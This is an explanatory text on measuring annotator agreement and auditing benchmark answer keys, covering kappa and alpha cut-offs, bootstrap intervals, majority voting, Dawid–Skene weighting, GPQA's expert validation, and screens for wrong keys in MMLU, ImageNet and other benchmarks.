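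A single agreement coefficient for a mixed benchmark can hide low agreement on part of it. Artstein reports a project in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097 for deliberately evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The overall figure was high because the annotators agreed that evasive replies were generally less coherent, but they agreed little on which evasive replies were more coherent than others. A benchmark that spans several subjects or types of question needs a separate figure for each.

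These separate figures can be hard to compare when the labels have different frequencies. Soares de Lima and colleagues found an alpha of 0.748 for mathematical arguments, 0.582 for everyday ones and 0.551 for legal ones. But raw agreement was higher for the everyday and legal arguments, where a single label covered 94% and 84% of the items.

### Confidence intervals

An agreement coefficient varies from sample to sample, and the bootstrap estimates by how much. For a sample of 100 labelled items, the method draws 100 items at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all the labels of an item together, computes the coefficient, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

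Hayes and Krippendorff use a variant that draws pairs of labels instead of items. For the 40 newspaper articles, they drew 10,000 samples of 239 pairs each and obtained an interval from 0.708 to 0.808 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. The method also gives the probability that the true value lies below a required minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. The interval is probably too narrow, because 239 pairs carry less information than 239 independent observations. Five ratings of one article form ten pairs, which have ratings in common and share the peculiarities of the article. Menzner and Leidner say that resampling must respect the structure of items and annotators, and drawing whole items comes closer to that.

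Kappa is much more uncertain when labels are skewed. For the pharmacists' balanced sample, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval for kappa of about 0.73 to 0.95. For the skewed sample, the interval is about −0.07 to 0.65, because the estimate depends so heavily on the two replies that both pharmacists called unsafe. About 13% of bootstrap samples would contain neither reply, and kappa would then be zero or negative. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule that a sample should be large enough for every label to produce at least five agreements by chance. For a label with a 6% share, that requires about 1,400 items.

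Resampling items also leaves the annotators unchanged. The interval describes how well the same two pharmacists might have agreed on other replies, but doesn't account for how differently two other pharmacists might read the rubric. Measuring that difference requires labels from more annotators.

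## Judging whether agreement is high enough and settling disputed answers

Once a benchmark maker has an agreement coefficient and its confidence interval, they still have to decide whether the labels are good enough to use and what to put in the answer key for items the annotators disagreed on.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.800 before anyone relies on a set of labels, and allows tentative conclusions when alpha is at least 0.667. The ATLAS.ti manual page *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, which follows the 2019 edition of his textbook, gives sample sizes for testing whether alpha meets a minimum of 0.667, 0.800 or 0.900.

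The 0.8 threshold began as a remark in the 1980 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, explain that he was writing about researchers who look for correlations between two hand-coded variables. He had noticed that such correlations tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. Computational linguists adopted the threshold after Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) urged them to borrow kappa from content analysis, and many came to treat it as a guarantee of quality. Krippendorff later became stricter, and in 2004 he called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

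The other common standard is a verbal scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents it alongside a version that the statistician Douglas Altman adapted in 1991.

| Kappa | Altman | Landis and Koch |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Very good | Almost perfect |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Good | Substantial |
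| Above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| From 0 to 0.20 | Poor | Slight |
| Negative | No label | Poor |

Landis and Koch wrote that the divisions of their kappa scale were "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as an aid to discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, fewer than half, but the resulting kappa of 0.21 counts as "fair" on that scale.

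### Why no cut-off is a law

Grouping the rating categories differently can move the same ratings across a cut-off. In the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a health visitor and a family doctor rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent, and kappa was 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raises kappa to 0.19, and also merging "good" with "excellent" raises it to 0.31, which changes the level of agreement from slight to fair. Prevalence matters just as much. The two pharmacists' 92% agreement gave a kappa of 0.29 in one sample and 0.84 in another.

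A reported kappa may also be computed on different decisions than the reader assumes. For *MHQA* (2025), a benchmark of mental health questions, two psychologists either accepted each proposed answer or gave another. They accepted 97.0% and 97.9% of the answers, yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.44 and calls it moderate. If the correct options were spread fairly evenly over the answer positions, a kappa computed on the chosen options would be above 0.9. The reported value fits a kappa computed on the accept-or-reject decisions, with only about 1% of the answers rejected by both psychologists. It would then measure how well they agreed on which answers were wrong. Seeing the proposed answers first may also have raised the acceptance rates.

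A cut-off should apply to the labels that the benchmark actually uses. If the key contains averages of several ratings, the agreement between single raters understates its reliability. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) measured the difference with two repetitions of the word-similarity ratings in WS353. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts such gains. If $r$ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

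$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

which gives 0.946 for $r = 0.574$ and $k = 13$. A task with a single-rating reliability of 0.50 would need four ratings per item to reach 0.80. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from rater to rater, so a misconception that they all share survives it.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, object that the usual thresholds suit the conditions in which researchers once worked, with two graduate students, detailed guidelines and balanced data. Online workers from many backgrounds now judge subjective matters, and agreement on whether a comment is toxic typically lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Instead of a fixed threshold, they propose a comparison with a second group that labels the same items. Let $\kappa_x$ be the chance-corrected agreement between members of different groups, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the agreement within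 each group. The comparison is

$$\frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}.$$

If agreement is 0.40 within each group and 0.38 between them, the ratio of between-group to within-group agreement is 0.95, so people disagree with the other group only slightly more than with their own. If agreement between the groups is only 0.20, the ratio is 0.50 and the choice of group matters a great deal. A high ratio does not show that the labels are reliable, however. Two groups with an internal agreement of 0.40 can reach a ratio of 1, and an answer key with one person's label per item would still be unreliable.

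An alpha of 0.80 remains a reasonable default minimum where one annotator will label each remaining item. The benchmark maker should set the minimum before collecting labels and compare it with the lower end of the confidence interval. The newspaper ratings in the previous section had an alpha of 0.76 and an interval from 0.708 to 0.808, so they pass a minimum of 0.667 but not one of 0.800.

### Random and systematic disagreement

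Two sets of labels with the same agreement coefficient can do very different amounts of harm. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with simulated data, in which they knew every correct label. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that partly predicted it. They made 200 corrupted versions of the labels to imitate a human annotator, with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 items with corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels.

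When the annotator's errors were random, the network had no pattern to learn from them. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, so testing it on the corrupted labels understated its performance. In other runs, the simulated annotator overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas this raised its score on the corrupted test labels. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the correct label very well. When the feature was a weak predictor, it could happen even at kappas above 0.8, so labels that met the usual agreement threshold could still make a model look better than it was.

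General-purpose models rarely train on a benchmark's own labels, so the result applies to them only when they share the annotators' habits, as they may if they learned from similar text. Suppose the answer key for 100 replies, each labelled safe or unsafe, has ten errors, all of them unsafe replies of one kind that the annotators labelled safe. A model that judges every reply correctly scores 90%, while a model that makes the same ten mistakes as the annotators scores 100%. If the key's ten errors were instead scattered at random, the first model would still score 90%, but the second would score about 82%, so the more accurate model would rank first.

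Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the disagreements by taking only the items on which two annotators differ and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. The test is useless with only two labels, because if one annotator chose "safe", the other must have chosen "unsafe". With more labels, excluding the matching pairs creates some association even when the disagreements are random, so the test has to allow for that.

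Counting how many disagreements go in each direction is simpler and works with two labels or any ordered scale. The neurologists differed on 85 of the Winnipeg patients, and in 70 of those cases the Winnipeg neurologist was more certain of multiple sclerosis. Random errors would hardly ever split so unevenly. The two doctors apparently had different thresholds for calling a case certain, and written criteria could narrow that gap.

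### Finding out why annotators disagree

Unclear instructions cause the same confusion across different annotators and items. Computing agreement separately for each label or rubric criterion shows where the confusion is. Suppose pharmacists agree on everything except whether "be careful with that combination" counts as a warning about bleeding. Adding a rule that the reply must mention bleeding should then raise agreement on new replies. If it does not, the rubric's wording was not the main problem.

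Instructions can also be unclear about the purpose of the task. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers treat annotator disagreement, describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues on judging outfits. Some annotators decided whether an outfit matched a description, and others decided whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less willing to find a violation than to say the described features were present, probably because they thought about the consequences for the wearer. Annotators who don't know what their labels are for will imagine a purpose, and they may not all imagine the same one.

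Carelessness and lack of knowledge affect an annotator's labels across many items. If two annotators agree on 85% of the items and each agrees with the third on only 55%, the third annotator's work needs a closer look. Useful checks include the time spent per item, a few repeated items, and control items so clear that no competent reader could dispute the answer. The control items are important because disagreement alone is poor evidence of bad work. The third annotator may be the only one who knows the subject, or the only member of the community that the text is about.

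Some items are ambiguous, and annotators tend to disagree on those items regardless of who they are. "Which planet has the most known moons?" had different answers at different times in 2023, so two careful annotators using sources a few months apart would have disagreed. Asking annotators for a one-sentence reason usually reveals this kind of ambiguity quickly, and adding a date to the question removes it.

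Annotators still hold different views after the benchmark maker has fixed the wording and removed careless work. They may agree with others who share some experience or opinion and disagree with the rest. In work that Fleisig and colleagues summarise, people's social media use and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem helped to predict how they labelled hate speech. So did race, but gender and education did not. Language also causes differences, and some "errors" by Venezuelan image labellers arose because a Spanish word and its English translation cover slightly different sets of objects. Collecting only annotators' age and gender would therefore miss much of the reason they disagree.

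### Majority votes and expert adjudication

The simplest way to settle an answer is to take the label that most annotators chose. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If three annotators are each right only half the time, their majority vote is also right only half the time. If all three rely on the school diagram that wrongly assigns each taste to a separate part of the tongue, they will vote for the same wrong answer.

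Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, tested whether majority votes can be repeated. They reran nine checks in which an earlier team had asked five online workers per item to check labels in well-known benchmarks, then compared the two sets of majority votes. For three text collections, alpha was about 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero. On the film reviews, for example, the two votes agreed on 59% of items, when chance alone would have given 56%. For six image collections, alpha ranged from 0.38 to 0.58. An algorithm had picked out the items as probably mislabelled, and such items are harder than average, so these figures do not describe the benchmarks as a whole.

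The team then hired workers with better records to label 100 items from each collection, in two separate groups of five. Alpha between the groups' majority votes was higher than before in all nine collections, rising from 0.07 to 0.64 for product reviews and from 0.07 to 0.38 for film reviews. Some of the improvement may have occurred because one team collected both new sets of votes, whereas the first comparison was between two studies run by different teams at least several months apart. Still, the study provides no evidence that a majority vote of five careless labels produces a good one.

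In expert adjudication, another expert rules on the disputed items. The adjudicator should answer each item before seeing the key or the earlier labels, and can then read the annotators' written reasons without their names. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a similar order when a language model audited medical questions. The model first chose its own answer, then gave the key one of five verdicts: right, right but no better than another option, unclear or faulty, wrong, or out of date. A human adjudicator needs the same range of verdicts, because someone who may only choose between A and B will choose one even when both are right.

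The audit also included questions that every tested model had answered correctly. Adjudicators should likewise see some items that the annotators agreed on, because annotators can make the same mistake.

Adjudication works badly when experts are divided. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions, two clinicians judged 319 questions from an adversarial version of the medical benchmark MedQA. They agreed on 60.8%, with a kappa of 0.51. *FindTheFlaws* kept the questions on which at least one clinician had agreed with the answer key, but further clinicians agreed with the retained labels only 53.6% of the time. When experts disagree this much, a single adjudicator's ruling is another opinion, so the key should not present it as settled.

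### Weighting annotators by their error rates

A majority vote gives a careful expert and a guessing novice equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative for medical records that contain errors from several observers. Their model estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without needing the correct labels, and weights the annotators accordingly.

Suppose that three annotators answer a yes-or-no item and that their accuracies, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, are already known. Each is equally accurate on "yes" items and "no" items, and before anyone answers, yes and no are equally likely. The first annotator says yes and the other two say no. If the true answer is yes, the first is right and the others are wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If it is no, the probability of the same three labels is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$.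 The probability of yes is therefore

$$\frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.80.$$

If one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 says yes and two with an accuracy of 0.6 say no, yes is four times as likely to be correct, even though the majority says no. This assumes that the annotators make errors independently and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The first annotator's label favors yes by odds of 9 to 1, while each of the others' labels favors no by only 1.5 to 1. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6, all saying no, to outweigh the first one's yes.

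The result also depends on how common each answer is. If the correct answer is "yes" for only 10% of items, the probability that "yes" is correct here falls to $0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0324) = 0.31$, and "no" becomes the better answer.

In practice the accuracies are unknown. Let $p_k$ be the share of items whose true label is $k$, and let $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ be the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. These probabilities allow for an annotator who recognises nearly all safe replies but misses half of the unsafe ones. If annotator $j$ gave item $i$ the label $l_{ij}$, then

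$$P(\text{truth of item } i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}.$$

The calculation usually starts from the vote shares, so an item with two votes for yes and one for no starts with a 0.67 probability of yes. The program provisionally treats these probabilities as correct and estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error and how common each label is. It then uses those estimates to recompute each item's probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

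The product in the formula is valid only if annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If they don't, the model can assign a high probability to a wrong label. Suppose four of five annotators learned physiology from the same outdated textbook. They agree with one another on item after item, so the model estimates a low error rate for them and a high one for the fifth, who is right. It then gives less weight to the fifth annotator's labels on other items too. The standard model also ignores differences in difficulty between items with the same true label, and its estimates are unstable for people who labelled only a few items. Control items help because the error rates are then estimated partly from known answers rather than from agreement alone.

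Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker cite two studies, one comparing seven methods of combining annotators' labels and the other comparing 17. Both found that no method was consistently best and that majority voting was a reasonable baseline. A sensible procedure is to compute both the majority vote and the Dawid–Skene answer and send the items on which they differ to an adjudicator.

### How GPQA validated its questions

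GPQA is a benchmark of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its makers put unusual effort into independent checks. An expert wrote each question, then a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could revise the question before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these non-experts were right only 34% of the time, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web.

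David Rein, who led the project, gave the experts' figures in a post on an NYU website. Before any questions were filtered out, the validating experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. The team read the validators' comments on the other 35% and found that the validators acknowledged or described their own mistake in a quarter of these cases. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

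Agreement of 65% or 74% is low by the usual cut-offs. With four equally likely answer positions, chance agreement is 25%, so the chance-corrected values are 0.53 and 0.65, the second just below Krippendorff's limit for tentative conclusions. But some disagreements came from faulty questions and others from sound questions that the validators found too hard. A low coefficient on questions at the edge of a specialism doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the validators' comments were very useful.

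Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To be included, a question had to be answered correctly by both validators, or by one if the other had made a clear mistake, and most non-experts had to get it wrong. LabIndex, a website that catalogues benchmarks, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If that figure averages the two validators, one validator answered incorrectly on more than a third of the questions.

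Two matching experts do not prove that a key is right, since they may reach the writer's answer by luck or by the same error. Rein put the share of sound Diamond questions between 74% and 100%, and guessed that it was near the top. A rough calculation shows what the guess depends on. Let $f$ be the share of broken questions before filtering, $m$ the chance that a validator matches the key of a broken question, and $a$ the same chance for a sound one. Among questions that both validators match, the broken share is

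$$\frac{f m^2}{f m^2 + (1-f)\,a^2}.$$

With $f = 0.26$ and $a$ chosen so that overall agreement is 65%, about 3% of the selected questions are broken if validators match broken keys only by guessing ($m = 0.25$). The figure is 15% if validators share enough of the writers' misconceptions to match half of the broken keys ($m = 0.5$). Selecting questions that non-experts get wrong probably raises both figures, because non-experts also tend to get broken questions wrong.

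One physics question shows how a fault could pass through the process. It attributed Kraus operators, which describe how a quantum system changes, to a state instead of a process, and one of its formulas was wrong. The first validator answered incorrectly, blamed a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out the wording, but the writers revised questions only once, after the first validation, so the wording was not corrected. A physicist who later contacted the team could still identify the intended answer by elimination. The validators' agreement was good evidence of which option the writer meant, but much weaker evidence that the question was correct.

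Later checks have found some faults but have not established how many there are. The *FindTheFlaws* team hired experts to work with Diamond questions and dropped those the experts considered incorrect or indeterminate. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% may be invalid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) screened 165 Diamond questions for keys that fit badly with the pattern of many models' answers, and flagged six. The paper treats all six keys as correct because non-experts had no reliable way to judge them. It suggests that stronger models were misled by a plausible wrong option, but a wrong key could produce the same pattern, so only a specialist can settle those six.

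The remaining errors matter more now that models are close to full marks. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) records a top score of 95.45%, or 189 of 198, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. If 8% of the questions, about 16, are invalid, a model that missed only nine questions must have given the expected answer to at least seven of the invalid ones. Rein anticipated this in his post, arguing that question writers' mistakes can be predictable and that models scoring above the ceiling set by the valid questions may be getting better at predicting those mistakes. Contamination would also lead models to give the expected answers to invalid questions.

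### Keeping the spread of labels

All these methods are meant to produce one answer per item. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that there is often no single correct label. In their view, disagreement carries information about the text, the annotators and the set of labels, and a majority vote discards it.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, some readers accept that "A man is performing for an audience" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on a stage," while others point out that he might be rehearsing. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski showed in 2019 that such disagreements often persist when researchers collect more ratings or give raters more context. A year later, Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published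 ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of more than 4,000 items and also contains much disagreement.

Suppose 56% of readers would say the audience follows and 44% would say it does neither. With five annotators, the majority would choose the second answer 39% of the time. An answer key based on that vote is close to random, and the benchmark would mark a model wrong for a reading that nearly half of readers share. Recording the share of annotators who chose each answer avoids this. A benchmark could compare those shares with the probabilities the model gives to each answer, or give partial credit for the less popular reading.

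Fleisig and colleagues call the wider movement perspectivism and argue for it partly on grounds of fairness. Majority labels favour the groups with the most annotators, and one study they cite found that aggregated labels disproportionately matched those of white annotators. If a benchmark tests whether models recognise abuse aimed at a small community, the majority may outvote the annotators who understand that abuse best.

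They also note that spam looks like disagreement, so a benchmark maker who wants to keep every opinion can no longer use low agreement as a sign of bad work, and that asking more of minority annotators may burden them without benefiting them. Scoring is also unsettled. Most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels, because a model typically gives one output and researchers lack other good measures of its quality. The same problem arises when language models act as graders and a rubric allows more than one rating.

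Some questions, however, do have one correct answer. If 30% of annotators believe that only the tip of the tongue tastes sweetness, that share reflects what they were taught, and a model shouldn't get 30% credit for repeating the mistake. Fleisig and colleagues answer that even apparently clear tasks produce disagreement, so no set of tasks is free of it. That is true, but people also disagree because they miscalculate or misremember, so not every disagreement has two defensible sides. The perspectivist case is strong for tone, offensiveness and loosely worded inferences, and weak for arithmetic and pharmacology, so a benchmark maker has to decide item by item whether to apply it.

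### Telling the two kinds of item apart

The best way to tell a question of fact from a question of judgement is to check whether something other than opinion, such as a calculation, a program run or a dated official record, could settle it. A benchmark maker can ask each item's author what evidence would change the answer key. An author who cannot name any has probably written a question of judgement.

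If annotators still disagree even though evidence exists, the benchmark's maker can save their original labels and then have them exchange written reasons anonymously. If one annotator finds a mistake in their own work, as GPQA's validators did in a quarter of their disagreements, the item probably has a single answer. If the annotators understand each other's reasons and neither changes their answer, the maker should check whether the item leaves out a condition that affects the answer. For example, pharmacists who disagree on whether a dose is safe may agree once the question gives the patient's age and kidney function.

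A second panel also helps show why annotators disagree. Careless errors vary from panel to panel, but the share of annotators choosing each answer should stay about the same if the cause is a real division of opinion or a common misconception, such as the one about the tongue. Stable shares rule out carelessness as the main cause, but they support keeping several answers only when no outside evidence favours one of them.

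An item with a single answer can keep one key and the evidence for it. For an item with several defensible answers, the key should list them all or store the share of annotators who chose each. The benchmark's maker should repair a faulty item and have new annotators label it, or remove it and report the removal, since dropping disputed items changes what the benchmark covers.

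## Finding wrong answers in an existing answer key

Most people who use a benchmark did not write its answer key. Having experts rework thousands of hard questions would cost more than most auditors can spend. A cheaper audit starts with a random sample to estimate roughly how many items are faulty. The auditors then screen the remaining items for possible faults and have qualified people judge the flagged ones without seeing the key. Finally, they correct or remove the faulty items and publish a new version.

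Precision and recall describe how well a screen works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are broken, and recall is the share of all broken items that the screen flags. Flagging only the most suspicious items usually raises precision and lowers recall. Auditors measure precision by judging the flagged items. To measure recall, they also need to know how many broken items the screen did not flag, which is one reason to begin with a random sample.

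### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen items from a benchmark of 5,000 and find 20 broken ones. The estimated error rate is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.4% to 10.1%, so the whole benchmark probably has between 220 and 505 broken items. If the experts had found none, the rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit after $n$ items without an error is about $3/n$. If a screen later flags 8 of these 20 broken items, its recall is about 40%.

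Auditors often check the same number of items from each subject, so that small subjects get enough attention. They then have to weight the results. If subject $h$ has a share $W_h$ of the benchmark's items and an error rate $e_h$ in the sample, the overall estimate is

$$\hat{e} = \sum_h W_h\,e_h.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 200 virology questions, half of them broken, and 1,800 law questions, 5% of them broken. A reviewer who checked 100 questions from each subject would find about 55 broken ones in 200, or 27.5%. Weighting each subject's rate by its share of the benchmark gives the correct figure, $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$.

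The best-known check of this kind is *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which examined Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects. Researchers reviewed a large sample of its questions by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux. They found errors in more than 9% of the sampled questions, but their stratified estimate for all of MMLU was 6.49%. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors. The key was wrong for 33%, the question was unclear for 14%, and 4% had several correct answers. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of a model's virology score.

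### When every model rejects the key

The simplest screen is to run several strong models and flag each question where they all choose the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions, and flagged 69 where all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The researchers settled 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' answer was right in 61. One of the other two questions had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose a different option from the models.

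One of the 69 questions was how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The answer in the key was that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. Their answer is correct, because GDP counts the purchase as consumption and then subtracts it as an import.

Even if the key is right in all six unsettled cases, the precision of this screen was 63 out of 69, or 91%. Its recall was only 40%, because it flagged 34 of the 85 questions, out of 5,406, whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The screen doesn't flag an item if even one model's answer matches the key. That model may have made the same mistake as the question's writer or picked another defensible option on an ambiguous question, or the published answer may have been in its training data. Requiring only 11 of the 12 models to agree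 would find more errors but also send more sound items to the reviewers.

Human review was incomplete too. Of the 63 wrong keys that the screen found, MMLU-Redux had listed 34. If its reviewers examined all 5,406 questions, they missed nearly half of the errors on which every model agreed. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one search finds $n_1$ errors, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

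$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{85 \times 63}{34} \approx 158.$$

The estimate of 158 wrong keys is about 3% of the questions, not counting those that are only unclearly worded. The formula assumes that an error found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. But blatant errors are easier for both people and models to notice, so the true number is probably above 158.

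High precision also depends on the models being better at the task than the people who wrote the key. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Flagging every question where the unanimous answer differed from the key would have flagged about 8% of the benchmark, probably mostly because of the models' mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found on GPQA that models from different companies can also share a confident error.

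A panel of three models flags more questions than a panel of 12, but with less certainty. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to screen MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers agreed with each other and differed from the key, though for 17 of these only two models had given a readable answer. An earlier study using new human labels had found a similar error rate in MMStar, but the two studies may have flagged different questions. Someone still has to judge the 134 questions to establish whether the key is wrong.

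### Item response theory

A screen can consider which models miss an item as well as how many. On a sound item, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. On an item with a wrong key, the pattern often reverses, because the stronger models answer correctly and are marked wrong, while some of the weaker ones match the key by guessing.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, describes these patterns with a curve for each item. In the version with four parameters, a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key of item $i$ with probability

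$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}.$$

The floor $c_i$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, which is about 0.25 if the model guesses among four options. The ceiling $d_i$ is the same chance for an extremely strong model. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling, and $a_i$ sets how steeply the curve changes there. An item with a wrong key has a low ceiling, whereas a hard item with a correct key has a high $b_i$ but a ceiling near 1, since a strong enough model would get it right.

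*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* turns this into a screen. Its researchers collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability from the items on which better models did better. Then they fitted two curves to every item, one with the ceiling fixed at 1 and the other with it fixed at 0, and compared how well each explained the answers. If $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of fit that is higher for a better explanation, the score is

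$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1).$$

An item with a positive score is flagged because its key may be wrong. Suppose that three of five weak models match the key and none of five strong models does. A curve with its ceiling at 1 can't fall as ability rises, so its best fit is flat at 0.3, the overall share of matches. Its log-likelihood is $3\ln 0.3 + 7\ln 0.7 = -6.11$. A curve with its ceiling at 0 can fall from 0.6 for the weak models to 0 for the strong ones, which gives $3\ln 0.6 + 2\ln 0.4 = -3.37$. The difference is 2.74, or 0.27 per model, so the item is flagged.

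Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874 items with positive scores, 81% had either wrong labels or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These percentages imply about 710 faulty items with positive scores and about 550 among the rest, so recall was roughly 56%. GPT-5.4 decided which items were faulty by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake about an item, the screen and the verdict will both treat the key as wrong, so precision might be lower if human experts judged the items.

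Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key is much simpler than fitting curves and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting the votes of all models equally gave 73.5%, so most of the benefit comes from giving more weight to strong models. The curves rank items better further down the list, but they need item-level results from many models of varied ability and cannot use items on which every model gives the same answer. The researchers removed 1,685 such items before fitting and separately examined those that all models missed.

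Reading the flagged items by hand showed where many of the errors came from. Some came from the rules used to generate a benchmark's labels. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the reply labelled as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from older benchmarks. JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell a correct reply from an incorrect one, takes many of its questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It adds newly generated replies to each question and uses the MMLU-Pro key to decide which are correct. If the key gives C when the right answer is B, JudgeBench labels a reply that argues for C as the better one, and a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. Correcting MMLU-Pro later does not correct the labels already in JudgeBench. An auditor who finds a wrong key should therefore look for both the source of the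 error and other benchmarks that reuse the key.

### Items that no model gets right

Another common way to look for wrong labels is to flag every item that all models fail, whether or not they agree on an answer. Benchmark makers use the same rule to build harder tests, assuming that these items are difficult. But a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong, so the rule selects mislabeled items along with hard ones.

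Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strong this effect is for images. ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects, has 50,000 validation images, and two separate teams had relabelled them all. Guo ran public image classifiers on them and counted the wrong labels among the images that the classifiers failed. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of images that survive the screen and $c$ the share of all wrongly labelled images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

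$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

Solving for $c$ gives the screen's recall, while $\theta$ is its precision.

| Rule for keeping an image | Images kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| One classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Each time the number of survivors halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The strictest rule gives an auditor a short list of mostly wrong labels, but it misses about four fifths of all the wrong labels. It is less useful to someone building a hard benchmark, who wants correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier had recognised. Only 11% of the strictest rule's survivors were of this kind. Many of the others had correct labels but showed several objects.

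These errors persist in published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 crops it was shown, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A used a similar rule, but its estimated error rate was only 10%, about the same as in ImageNet itself. Its classifiers chose among 200 classes instead of 1,000, and after the screening, people picked out clear images of single objects. When Guo applied the 200-class rule to ImageNet, 24% of the selected images had wrong labels, compared with the 60% expected from the usual pattern. The human selection probably accounts for much of the remaining difference.

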